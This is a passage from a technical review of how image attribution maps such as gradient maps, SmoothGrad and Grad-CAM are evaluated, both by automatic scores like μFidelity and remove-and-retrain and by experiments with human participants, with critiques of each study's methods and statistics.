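Muzellec and colleagues checked their scores for bias by comparing two kinds of map that do not depend on the network. One kind consisted of randomly placed Gaussian blobs, and the other had the same pixel values scattered across the image.

| Map | Faithfulness | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.189 | 0.390 |
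| Random blob | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Same pixels, scattered | 0.041 | 0.310 |

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that μFidelity favours high frequencies, and use this to explain why filtering didn't improve μFidelity scores. The bias is clearly large, since a scattered map with no information scores almost as high as RISE, but high frequencies may not be the cause.

If the random sets contain different numbers of pixels, covering a larger set usually lowers the class score more. A larger set also has a higher total attribution if the map is positive everywhere, whether or not its values are meaningful. The correlation then partly measures set size. For a scattered map, the total attribution in a set is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, while for a blob it mostly depends on whether the set overlaps the blob. μFidelity therefore favours evenly spread maps, and a uniform grey map, which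 contains no high frequencies, would score better than the scattered one. Muzellec and colleagues don't say whether the size of their sets varied, but scoring a grey map would be an easy way to check for this effect.

### Tuning on the score

Muzellec and colleagues chose FORGrad's cut-off to maximise faithfulness, so the procedure partly guarantees a higher faithfulness score after filtering. Computing the final scores on separate images reduces the risk that the gain comes from a lucky sample, but not the risk that the cut-off is tuned to quirks of the score.

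The noise baseline gives a better idea of how much of the gain is real. Against it, the plain gradient's gain rises from 0.17 to 0.28, while SmoothGrad's shrinks from 0.14 to 0.03. μFidelity, which was not used for tuning, falls by 0.01 for both methods, but its own bias makes that hard to interpret. On ConvNeXt, filtering lowered the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.07, so the best cut-off for one set of images doesn't always improve the results on another.

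Filtering also improves the gradient map's stability score, from 0.67 to 0.53, but this is weak evidence too. A low-pass filter removes some frequencies from both of the maps being compared and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can't increase the Euclidean distance between them. If the score uses that distance on unrescaled maps, filtering can't worsen the score of a plain gradient map, even if it removes everything useful. This doesn't hold for Integrated Gradients, because the multiplication comes after the filter, and its stability score got slightly worse.

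### VarGrad's stability of 0.003

VarGrad and SquareGrad have stability scores about seventy times better than SmoothGrad's, although all three methods use the same kind of noisy copies. Most of this advantage probably comes from the small scale of squared values. For example, if a pixel's typical derivative is 0.05 for the original image and 0.06 for the noisy copy, the difference is 0.01, or 20%. The squares are 0.0025 and 0.0036, which differ by 0.0011, or 44%. The smaller absolute difference makes the pixel look nine times as stable, even though its relative change has more than doubled.

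The problem is obvious in the scores on ConvNeXt. The gradient map's stability score is 0.00007 there, compared with 0.67 on the ResNet50, and VarGrad's is 0.0000000001. ConvNeXt's derivatives are presumably much smaller, so the gap between the two gradient scores is not evidence that gradient maps are almost ten thousand times as stable on ConvNeXt.

Nishankar and colleagues (August 2026) avoid most of this by taking absolute values and rescaling every map to the range from 0 to 1 before they compute max-sensitivity. On a ResNet-50, the gradient map then scores 0.770, VarGrad 0.607 and SmoothGrad 0.242. VarGrad was far more stable than SmoothGrad in the other paper, but here it is less stable, with a score two and a half times as high. The two papers also use different software and noise, so this isn't a perfect test, but it strongly suggests that the 0.003 is mostly due to scale.

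On the Swin-B transformer, VarGrad's average reaches 73.5. Nishankar and colleagues think a few images with extreme values dominate this average. Rescaling makes such values worse, because one huge pixel pushes the rest of the map towards zero, and the whole map changes when that pixel does.

VarGrad's stability score of 0.003 also puts it first in the ranking by Muzellec and colleagues, who add faithfulness to μFidelity and subtract stability. VarGrad gets 0.82, and SmoothGrad is fourth with 0.46. With the stability scores from rescaled maps, VarGrad would get 0.21 and SmoothGrad 0.44.

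SmoothGrad is about three times as stable as the gradient map in both papers, and 1.9 to 3.9 times as stable on all eight networks in the 2026 benchmark. This agrees with the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues that more noise limits how quickly the map can change.

### Remove and retrain

Deletion shows the network half-erased images unlike anything in its training data. If the class probability falls, the missing pixels may have mattered, or the network may simply be reacting badly to a strange picture. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deal with this by training a new network on the altered images, a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

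1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace a fixed share of the pixels in each image, starting with the highest-ranked.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Do the same with a random ranking for comparison.

If the map found the useful pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than one trained after random removal.

On several large image datasets, Hooker and colleagues found that gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking, or did worse. SmoothGrad did no better than a single gradient map, and sometimes did worse, despite the extra computation. SquareGrad and VarGrad, however, did far better than random. The results of a smaller CIFAR-10 test by Kim and colleagues are consistent with these findings for the gradient map and SmoothGrad.

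Averaging alone therefore doesn't improve the ranking on this test, but squaring before averaging does. Hooker and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. Cancellation is an obvious possible explanation, because a pixel whose positive and negative derivatives cancel in SmoothGrad's mean can still rank near the top with SquareGrad.

A simpler possible explanation is that squaring discards the sign. If the software ranks signed values, it puts strongly negative pixels last, and squaring moves them to the front without any averaging. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) includes a squared version of the single gradient among its methods. Adding this version to remove and retrain would separate the effect of squaring from that of averaging.

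The test also seems likely to favour maps that remove whole regions. If an image consisted of identical neighbouring pairs of pixels, removing one pixel from each pair would lose no information, because the new network could learn to use the other, whereas removing both pixels from half the pairs would lose half the information. Real photographs are similar because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. Speckled and random rankings both leave many neighbours of the removed pixels in place, which could be why they score alike. Randomly placed blobs would be a fairer control for smooth maps than random pixels.

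*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also points out that missing pixels give the retrained network clues about the image. These clues can make an accurate map score worse. If a map traces a dog perfectly, removing the pixels it highlights leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the network can learn to identify the dog from that shape.

### Randomised weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests a weaker requirement, which is that a map explaining what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. One check replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compares the maps before and after. The other compares maps from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with those from a normally trained network.

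Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the first check on an Inception network. Integrated Gradients maps kept the outlines of the photograph even after the weights were randomized. When the researchers left out the multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and their SSIM similarity to the original map was about half as high. The outlines came from the photograph, which does not change with the weights.

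The result also depends on the measure of similarity. By rank correlation, the maps from both versions became almost unrelated to the original as soon as the last layer was randomized. Integrated Gradients with the multiplication would therefore pass the test if judged by pixel rankings but fail if judged by visible outlines.

Smoothing doesn't seem to affect these checks much. Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad also changed with the weights, as long as the multiplication was left out. Muzellec and colleagues ran the check on a ResNet50 with FORGrad, and each method that passed or failed without the filter did the same with it. Passing shows little, though, because a method that returned new random numbers every time would also pass.

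The experiment by Kokhlikyan and colleagues is more informative about the other scores, max-sensitivity and infidelity. Infidelity is the squared error when a map is used to predict how the model's score will change. The values below are averages over ten images for Integrated Gradients without the multiplication.

| Random layers | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.262 | 0.0001 |
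| Last layer only | 0.283 | 0.000002 |
| All layers | 0.295 | 3,497 |

Max-sensitivity is nearly the same for a trained network and a completely random one, so a stable map needn't reflect anything the network has learned. Randomizing the last layer improved infidelity about fiftyfold, even though the network could then no longer classify anything. The new layer probably produced smaller scores, which have smaller squared errors.

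### The explanation gap

Removal tests make large changes to the image, while a gradient describes tiny ones. The explanation gap instead measures how far a smoothed map departs from the original gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the smoothed network behind a map is usually inaccessible, so in practice they estimate the gap from the change in expected frequency (EF):

gap ≈ |EF(gradient map) − EF(smoothed map)|

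Their 2025 values, in the same scaled units as their expected frequencies, are:

| Method | Small ReLU network | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

Grad-CAM has the larger gap on the two ImageNet networks. On the small network, SmoothGrad departs slightly further from the gradient.

The estimate is a poor substitute for the definition. Whenever a method makes the map smoother, the estimated gap equals the drop in expected frequency. The trade-off that Mehrpanah and colleagues present between smoothness and faithfulness is therefore built into the estimate, which counts any gain in smoothness as an equal loss of faithfulness.

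The estimate also doesn't depend on where the attribution is. Moving or rotating a map leaves its power spectrum unchanged, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. But a gradient map shifted fifty pixels to the left, with wraparound at the edge, would highlight the wrong pixels and still have an estimated gap of zero.

The SmoothGrad map is itself the gradient of the blurred network, apart from sampling error, so no estimate is needed. One can subtract it from the original gradient map and square the difference.

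Filtering a gradient map makes it less faithful as measured by the estimated gap, but more faithful as measured by the Insertion and Deletion scores. Both results can be right, because a filtered map may be worse at predicting the effect of tiny pixel changes but better at ranking the regions whose removal would alter the model's decision.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Nishankar and colleagues included two faithfulness scores in their August 2026 benchmark. One, the Faithfulness Correlation, works much like μFidelity, and they computed it using 20 random sets of 224 pixels per image. Its averages for all methods and networks were between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test showed no consistent differences between methods (p = 0.57).

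The settings probably explain this. Each set covers less than half a percent of the image, so the network's output may barely change. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The scatter between images in the benchmark was 0.22 to 0.25, which is what chance would produce. Averages over 1,000 images should be precise to within about 0.007, so some differences on individual networks look too large for chance, but a method that does well on one network often does badly on another.

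Their other score, the Faithfulness Estimate, covers pixels in steps of 448 and compares the attributions with the changes in output. Higher is better.

| Network | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.160 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.050 | −0.034 | 0.079 |
| Swin-B | 0.159 | 0.030 | −0.045 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.228 | −0.269 | 0.008 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.307 | −0.328 | 0.153 |
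| MobileViT-v2 | 0.044 | −0.037 | −0.014 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.114 | 0.132 | 0.234 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.156 | 0.085 | 0.057 |

The speckled gradient map scores better than SmoothGrad on six of the eight networks and better than occlusion on five. If speckle were the main problem with gradient maps, one would expect nearly the opposite. But the evidence is weak, since the differences across all methods just miss statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). Taking absolute values may also put occlusion at a disadvantage, because a region that raises the score when covered then counts as strong evidence for the class.

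SmoothGrad does much better on localisation. In the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest pixel falls inside the object's bounding box, it beats the gradient map on all eight networks, for example by 97% to 82% on the ResNet-50. This score depends on a single pixel, which can easily be a stray one in a speckled map. A stricter version measures the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, where a random map gets 0.18. SmoothGrad's lead on this measure is small on the ResNet-50 (0.46 to 0.44) but larger on the ViT (0.40 to 0.30). Neither version accounts for classifiers that rely on the background.

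The benchmark's timings need some caution. SmoothGrad is listed as faster than the plain gradient, at 20.9 milliseconds per map compared with 31.9, which is hard to believe because SmoothGrad has to compute many gradients. Occlusion is by far the slowest method at 11 seconds per map, as expected, because it runs the network many times.

### Choosing the frequency band

FORGrad can only remove high frequencies. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (October 2025) presents FAMPE, a method that can emphasise either high or low frequencies. It repeatedly perturbs the image towards a different prediction and adds up the gradients along the way. Before computing each gradient, it splits the image into a low-frequency and a high-frequency band, adds random variation to each, and weights the low band by α and the high band by 1 − α. An α of 0 keeps only fine detail, and an α of 1 keeps only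 broad shapes.

The table gives average Insertion scores on 1,000 ImageNet images. AttEXplore is an earlier method that perturbs all frequencies alike.

| Network | AttEXplore | FAMPE, best fixed α | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.345 | 0.358 | 0.7 |
| VGG-16 | 0.280 | 0.291 | 0.8 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.383 | 0.442 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.477 | 0.503 | 0.8 |

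The high-frequency band scores better on two of the five networks, by a wide margin on MaxViT-T. Discarding fine detail there would presumably worsen the maps' scores. This result counts against the idea that low frequencies are always the informative ones, but it doesn't directly contradict FORGrad. FORGrad filters the gradients themselves, whereas FAMPE filters the images on which it computes gradients, and a gradient computed on a finely detailed image needn't be speckled.

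FAMPE's α, like FORGrad's cut-off, is chosen using the score it is supposed to improve. An optional version chooses α separately for each image with a quick, rough Insertion test. This raised the average Insertion score from 0.425 to 0.460, with gains on all five networks. To check whether the maps had really improved, the researchers compared localisation with that of the fixed α, using two measures on each network. Localisation improved significantly in three of the ten comparisons, got worse in one and showed no clear change in six. They recommend that anyone who tunes an attribution method on Insertion should also test it with an independent measure.

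## Experiments with people

Experiments with people have measured which maps participants prefer, how much they trust a map or the network it explains, and whether a map helps them with a task, such as predicting what the network will do next or noticing that it is faulty. Results on these three measures can conflict, because people can like and trust a map that is wrong.

### Learning a network's rule from its maps

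Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the largest of these experiments. They recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their attention checks. They treat understanding as the ability to predict a network's output on new images, including its mistakes. Each session went as follows:

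1. The participant studies five images, each with the network's prediction and, in most groups, an attribution map.
2. The participant predicts the network's answer for seven new images, without any maps. The five examples remain available for reference.

Each person completed three such sessions, answering 21 questions in total. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map can give away the answer. For example, if a method coloured every "wolf" image red, people could predict perfectly without learning how the network works.

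The study used three classification tasks, each with eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw maps from different attribution methods and one saw no maps. A control group saw maps of where a picture would draw a person's eye, which contain no information about the network. Each person belonged to only one group. In the two tasks with animals, the network was wrong on half the images, so people who simply named the animal would score about 50%.

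The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without maps and combined the results over the three sessions. They call this the utility of a method. A utility of 1.20 means that people were 1.2 times as accurate as those without maps. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
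| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Uninformative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The network in the husky task had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Averaged over the sessions, people without maps predicted its answers correctly 61.6% of the time. Gradient maps raised this to 65.6%, SmoothGrad to 74.0%, occlusion to 74.9% and Grad-CAM to 82.5%.

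The gradient group partly caught up. In the first session it scored 53.9%, 15 points behind the SmoothGrad group, but by the third it had reached 73.3% and the gap had narrowed to 5 points. Speckled maps may take more practice to read. But each percentage comes from only about 210 answers, so chance could move the gap by 5 points or more.

In the leaf task, the network distinguished two plant families that are hard to tell apart by leaf shape. Here the gradient map was as useful as SmoothGrad, and both were slightly more useful than the two coarse methods, occlusion and Grad-CAM.

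The fox task used a ResNet50 that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. No method helped. The methods ranked in almost the reverse order of the husky task, with the gradient map at the top and Grad-CAM at the bottom, but the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

Colin and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the best kind of map depends on the size of the features the network uses. Snow covers a large area, which a gradient map breaks up into scattered dots, so a reader can't tell whether the network uses the whole area or a complicated combination of small spots. In the leaf task, the network seems to rely on the leaf's veins or edge, thin lines that a gradient map can show but a coarse map blurs.

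This would explain why speckle seemed to be a problem in one task and not in the other. However, the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the two tasks also differ in their networks, images and difficulty.

Speckled maps didn't clearly slow people down either. In the husky task, the gradient group took 208 seconds on average, the SmoothGrad group 216 and the occlusion group 221. The Grad-CAM group was faster, at 169 seconds. It was also the fastest in the leaf task, at 155 seconds compared with 213 for the gradient group and 269 for the SmoothGrad group, although Grad-CAM maps were slightly less useful than the other two. Across all three tasks, the researchers found no relation between time and utility.

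### Why the asterisks don't rank the methods

The asterisks come from comparing each method with having no maps, so they don't show whether one method is better than another. In the leaf task, Integrated Gradients passed this test and occlusion didn't, but the two groups' average accuracies were 83.4% and 82.6%, a difference of less than 0.2 questions out of 21.

The husky result needs the same caution. SmoothGrad had a significant lead over no maps and the gradient map didn't, but the researchers don't report a direct comparison between the two. Their test, Tukey's honestly significant difference, requires about the same minimum gap between any two groups of similar size, so one can estimate the result. SmoothGrad's lead of 12.4 percentage points over no maps was significant (p = 0.034), while the 9.5-point lead of Integrated Gradients wasn't. SmoothGrad led the gradient map by 8.4 points,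 so that difference probably wouldn't have been significant. Grad-CAM led the gradient map by 16.9 points, which should be well above the minimum.

There is therefore good evidence that Grad-CAM was more useful than the gradient map for spotting a reliance on the background, but at best suggestive evidence that SmoothGrad was.

Colin and colleagues describe SmoothGrad as the most useful method they tested. It was the only one that beat having no maps in both the husky and the leaf task. However, Grad-CAM's utility was much higher for huskies (1.34 against 1.20) and only slightly lower for leaves (1.10 against 1.13). The claim depends on counting the tasks in which a method beat having no maps instead of comparing the sizes of the effects.

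The researchers also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the control group did worse than the group without maps. But the difference in the husky task was only 3 points, far too small to be significant in their test, and the control group did slightly better in the leaf task.

### File size as a measure of complexity

If speckle makes maps harder to use, maps that look more complicated should be less useful. An ideal measure of a map's complexity would be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. No general procedure can compute this, so Colin and colleagues approximated it with the map's file size after JPEG compression.

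JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 waves. A uniform block can be stored as one number, its average, but a block of random speckle takes many. File size therefore depends heavily on high-frequency content, so this comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to relating measured roughness to usefulness.

The relation between the maps' complexity and their usefulness varied by task. In the husky task, the two were strongly correlated, and the least complex maps were the most useful. In the leaf task, there was no clear relation. In the fox task, the maps weren't useful, but they weren't noticeably more complex than in the other tasks, so complexity can't explain why they failed.

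Even the husky correlation is weak evidence about speckle. It is based on only six methods, and with six data points a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The methods also differ in much more than the complexity of their maps. Grad-CAM had the simplest maps and the highest utility, but it also uses a different layer of the network and discards negative evidence.

File size doesn't distinguish useful detail from useless detail either. A map that traces the veins of a leaf needs a larger file than a map with one soft blob, even if every line is correct. This could be why complexity seemed to matter for a broad background but not for leaves.

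Faithfulness scores didn't predict utility any better. The researchers therefore considered another explanation for the fox results, that attribution maps show which parts of an image influence the network but not which features of those parts matter. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the reader still doesn't know whether the network tells the foxes apart by the size, shape or colour of their ears.

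To test this, they cut out the regions that each method marked as most important and measured how similar the regions from the two classes looked. They used LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a trained network and approximates human judgements of similarity. On their scale, where higher means more alike, the fox regions scored between 0.378 and 0.41 for every method. Most scores in the other tasks were lower.

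The Integrated Gradients result for the leaves doesn't fit this explanation. The method scored 0.411, as high as any method scored for the foxes, yet it significantly helped people predict the network's output. Maps may be less useful when regions look similar, but they can still help. If the explanation is right for the foxes, smoothing wouldn't solve the problem, because a cleaner picture of an ear still doesn't show which property of the ear matters.

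### Ratings of preference and trust

People who compare maps directly usually prefer the cleaner ones. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports ratings by 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. They saw gradient maps from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an internal blur layer, without knowing which network had produced which map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Finally, they chose the most comprehensible of three maps shown side by side.

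| | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Students often described the ordinary network's maps as "too noisy". Adversarial training accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust, and the blur layer added only 0.06 points. The blur layer had a larger effect on which map people found easiest to understand.

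However, the students trusted the less accurate networks more. On the study's two datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ordinary network classified 89.9% and 90.9% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 80.3% and 80.8% for the blurred network. The blurred network was far more accurate on images altered to fool it, but the students rated their trust in particular classifications, not this accuracy. The look of the map raised their trust even though the network behind it made about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images.

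The number of ratings is unclear. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* mentions 10 images in one sentence and 20 × 3 = 60 maps per person in another. If 65 people each rated 60 maps, there would be 3,900 ratings per question, or 1,300 per network. But for the question about information, the reported test statistic (F = 200.38) and p-value (7.82 × 10⁻⁷²) are consistent only if there were about 840 ratings in total, or 280 per network.

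The means and standard deviations don't match either number. They would give an F of about 141 with 280 ratings per network and about 655 with 1,300. The analysis also treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave many of them.

These problems probably don't affect the main result, since the gap between the ordinary network and the others is about one point. The difference of 0.06 in trust between the two adversarially trained networks is more doubtful. Its reported p-value is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is hard to believe for such a small difference between ratings with standard deviations of about 1.

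SmoothGrad didn't produce a similar improvement in an earlier study. Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, surveyed people who knew about machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods. Each survey had 24 questions and received 20 to 25 responses. In one, participants saw maps for misclassified images and rated whether the maps justified the mistake. SmoothGrad averaged 3.18 and the gradient map 3.26. In another, participants rated whether the maps for five photographs of the same bird species highlighted similar parts of the bird. SmoothGrad averaged 3.80 and the gradient map 3.79. Individual ratings had standard deviations of around 1, so the two methods practically tied in both surveys.

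The two studies are compatible. The students in 2026 compared maps from different networks, and many of them commented on how noisy the maps looked. The 2021 surveys compared methods applied to the same network, and their questions were about justification and consistency rather than appearance.

Samuel and colleagues also gave people a task with a right answer. Participants saw a picture of an animal and the maps for the network's four most likely classes, and had to pick the map for the true class. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

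| Method | Picked the right map | Justifies the mistake | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 31.7% | 3.26 | 3.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 22.2% | 3.11 | 3.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.9% | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| FullGrad | 23.7% | 3.36 | 4.51 |

FullGrad combines the gradient of the input with contributions from the biases in the network's layers. It had by far the highest rating for consistency, but people did no better than guessing when they tried to pick out the right FullGrad map. Grad-CAM did best in this task but had the lowest consistency rating of the nine methods. The ratings and the task used different images, so the comparison is less direct. Still, a simple explanation would be that FullGrad's maps look much the same whichever class they explain, which would make them seem consistent but hard to tell apart.

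People presumably look for the map that outlines the animal, so the task is biased towards methods that highlight whole animals. If a network recognised polar bears by the ice, a correct map would highlight the ice, and people would have difficulty picking it.

### Finding faulty networks

Trust is useful only if people trust good networks more than bad ones. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, more than 80% of whom had some experience with machine learning, to imagine they were quality testers at a company that sells image classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with a network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the network was ready for sale.

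The experiment had five conditions. Four used different networks: a normal one, one with random weights in its last layer, one trained on randomly labelled images, and one trained on photographs in which every dog breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. In the fifth, the normal network classified breeds it had not been trained on.

The gradient map and SmoothGrad didn't differ significantly in any of the five conditions. The average ratings for the two most informative conditions were:

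| Network | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

For the other faults, people mainly noticed that the predicted breeds were wrong and paid little attention to the maps. The researchers say this may be because people already know something about dogs. The predicted breeds helped less with the network that relied on backgrounds, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training images and the network could use them to get the breed right.

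People rated the faulty network 1.79 points below the normal one with SmoothGrad, and 1.53 points below it with the gradient map. This slightly favours SmoothGrad, but the difference between the two ratings of the faulty network could easily be due to chance (p = 0.137).

Integrated Gradients did worse than both. People who saw its maps rated the faulty network slightly higher than the normal one. The method carries the photograph's edges into its maps, which may have made the maps look alike for both networks.

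Ratings of the network that relied on backgrounds also varied widely. Most participants said the maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the network for sale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a map can show a fault correctly without leading people to a reliable decision.

### Clean maps in model development

If speckle were the main obstacle, clean maps should help people a lot. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with 42 people who had experience with machine learning. They chose SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM from seven attribution methods because these gave the simplest maps that still focused on vehicles, where simple meant few highlighted regions and little noise. Their experiment therefore can't show whether speckled maps would have been worse, but it does show how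 much people gain from maps chosen to look clean.

In one task, participants chose the better of two networks for detecting buses and trains. One had learned from mislabelled images and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's output. Some groups saw maps only for the training examples, and others also saw them during the test.

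The researchers also used simple rules and the correct answers to make artificial maps, which they call oracle explanations. When the task was to choose a network, the difference between the two oracle maps always indicated the right choice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Maps | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
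| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6 | 68.1 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without maps. The closest result was for the SmoothGrad group, which did worse than the group without maps during the test (p = 0.010, with a threshold of 0.0083).

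Each group had only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The SmoothGrad group scored 12 points above the group without maps in one condition and 19 points below it in the other, probably more because of who was in the groups than because of the maps. The reported error margins of 9 to 12 points look too small, because they match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, even though each person gave a dozen or more.

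The participants' written descriptions give another reason to doubt that clean maps are enough. The blurring task had a simple pattern: if the network detected no bus or train in the original image, blurring didn't change its answer. Of the people without maps, 83% mentioned this, compared with only 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Some of those who saw maps came up with complicated rules instead. One wrote that the network "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern."

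The percentage for people without maps comes from about six participants, but the difference is large. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had maps for every image focused on reading each map and missed patterns across images. A smoother map wouldn't prevent this.

A somewhat larger study found a small benefit. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 images. For each image, participants could look at 12 similar examples with the network's results. Those who also saw layer-wise relevance propagation maps for these examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer per person.

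### Preferring a map and understanding the network

Alqaraawi and colleagues also considered LIME, but chose layer-wise relevance propagation partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred its maps, which trace the outlines of objects, to LIME's patches. So people don't always favour the coarser map. The main experiment didn't include LIME, so it didn't test whether LIME's patches would have helped people predict the network's behaviour better.

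Preference is a poor guide because people who judge a map usually don't know what the network relies on. They can only compare the map with what they would look at themselves, which is normally the object. One comment in favour of the blurred network's maps in 2026 was that they matched the object better. That isn't a good reason to choose a map unless the network uses the object.

Suppose the husky network decides entirely by the background and answers "wolf" whenever there is snow. One map shows a clean highlight on the animal's face, and another shows scattered dots all over the snow. Many people would probably prefer the first map, although it is wrong.

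Suppose that half of the test images show a husky in snow or a wolf on grass. Someone who learned from the first map would expect the network to name the animal correctly, and would be right about its answer for only half of the images. Someone who learned from the second map and worked out that the dots meant snow could predict every answer. The second map would therefore score higher in a prediction test like the one by Colin and colleagues, even though people would prefer the first map in a survey.

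Muzellec and colleagues' random blobs are a more extreme example. People might well find one of these smooth but meaningless maps convincing if it happened to highlight the animal.

Clean maps are not always misleading. In the real husky experiment, the smoother maps were also more useful, but the researchers could only find this out by testing people's predictions.

### Varying speckle alone

None of these six studies varies only the amount of speckle. The smoother maps also explain a blurred or different network, or measure something else at a lower resolution. So if people do better with a smoother map than with a gradient map, the missing speckle is only one possible reason.

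Filtering a gradient map wouldn't fully separate these causes either, because the filter might remove useful detail along with the speckle. Adding speckle to a smooth map avoids this problem. With the husky network, for example, an experiment could go as follows:

1. Start with Grad-CAM maps, which helped people the most in this task.
2. Add random speckle at several strengths, with an average of zero in every small region, so that the broad pattern stays the same.
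3. Show each version to a different group of people.
4. Hide the maps and ask everyone to predict the network's answers for new images.

If utility fell from 1.34 towards the gradient map's 1.06 as the speckle increased, that would show that speckle itself makes maps harder to use. If utility stayed the same, the gradient map's poor result would have some other cause, such as highlighting the wrong regions.

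The experiment would need larger groups than those of Colin and colleagues. Judging from their p-values, scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With that much variation, a direct comparison of two groups would need about 55 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference, roughly the gap between SmoothGrad and the gradient map in the husky task.
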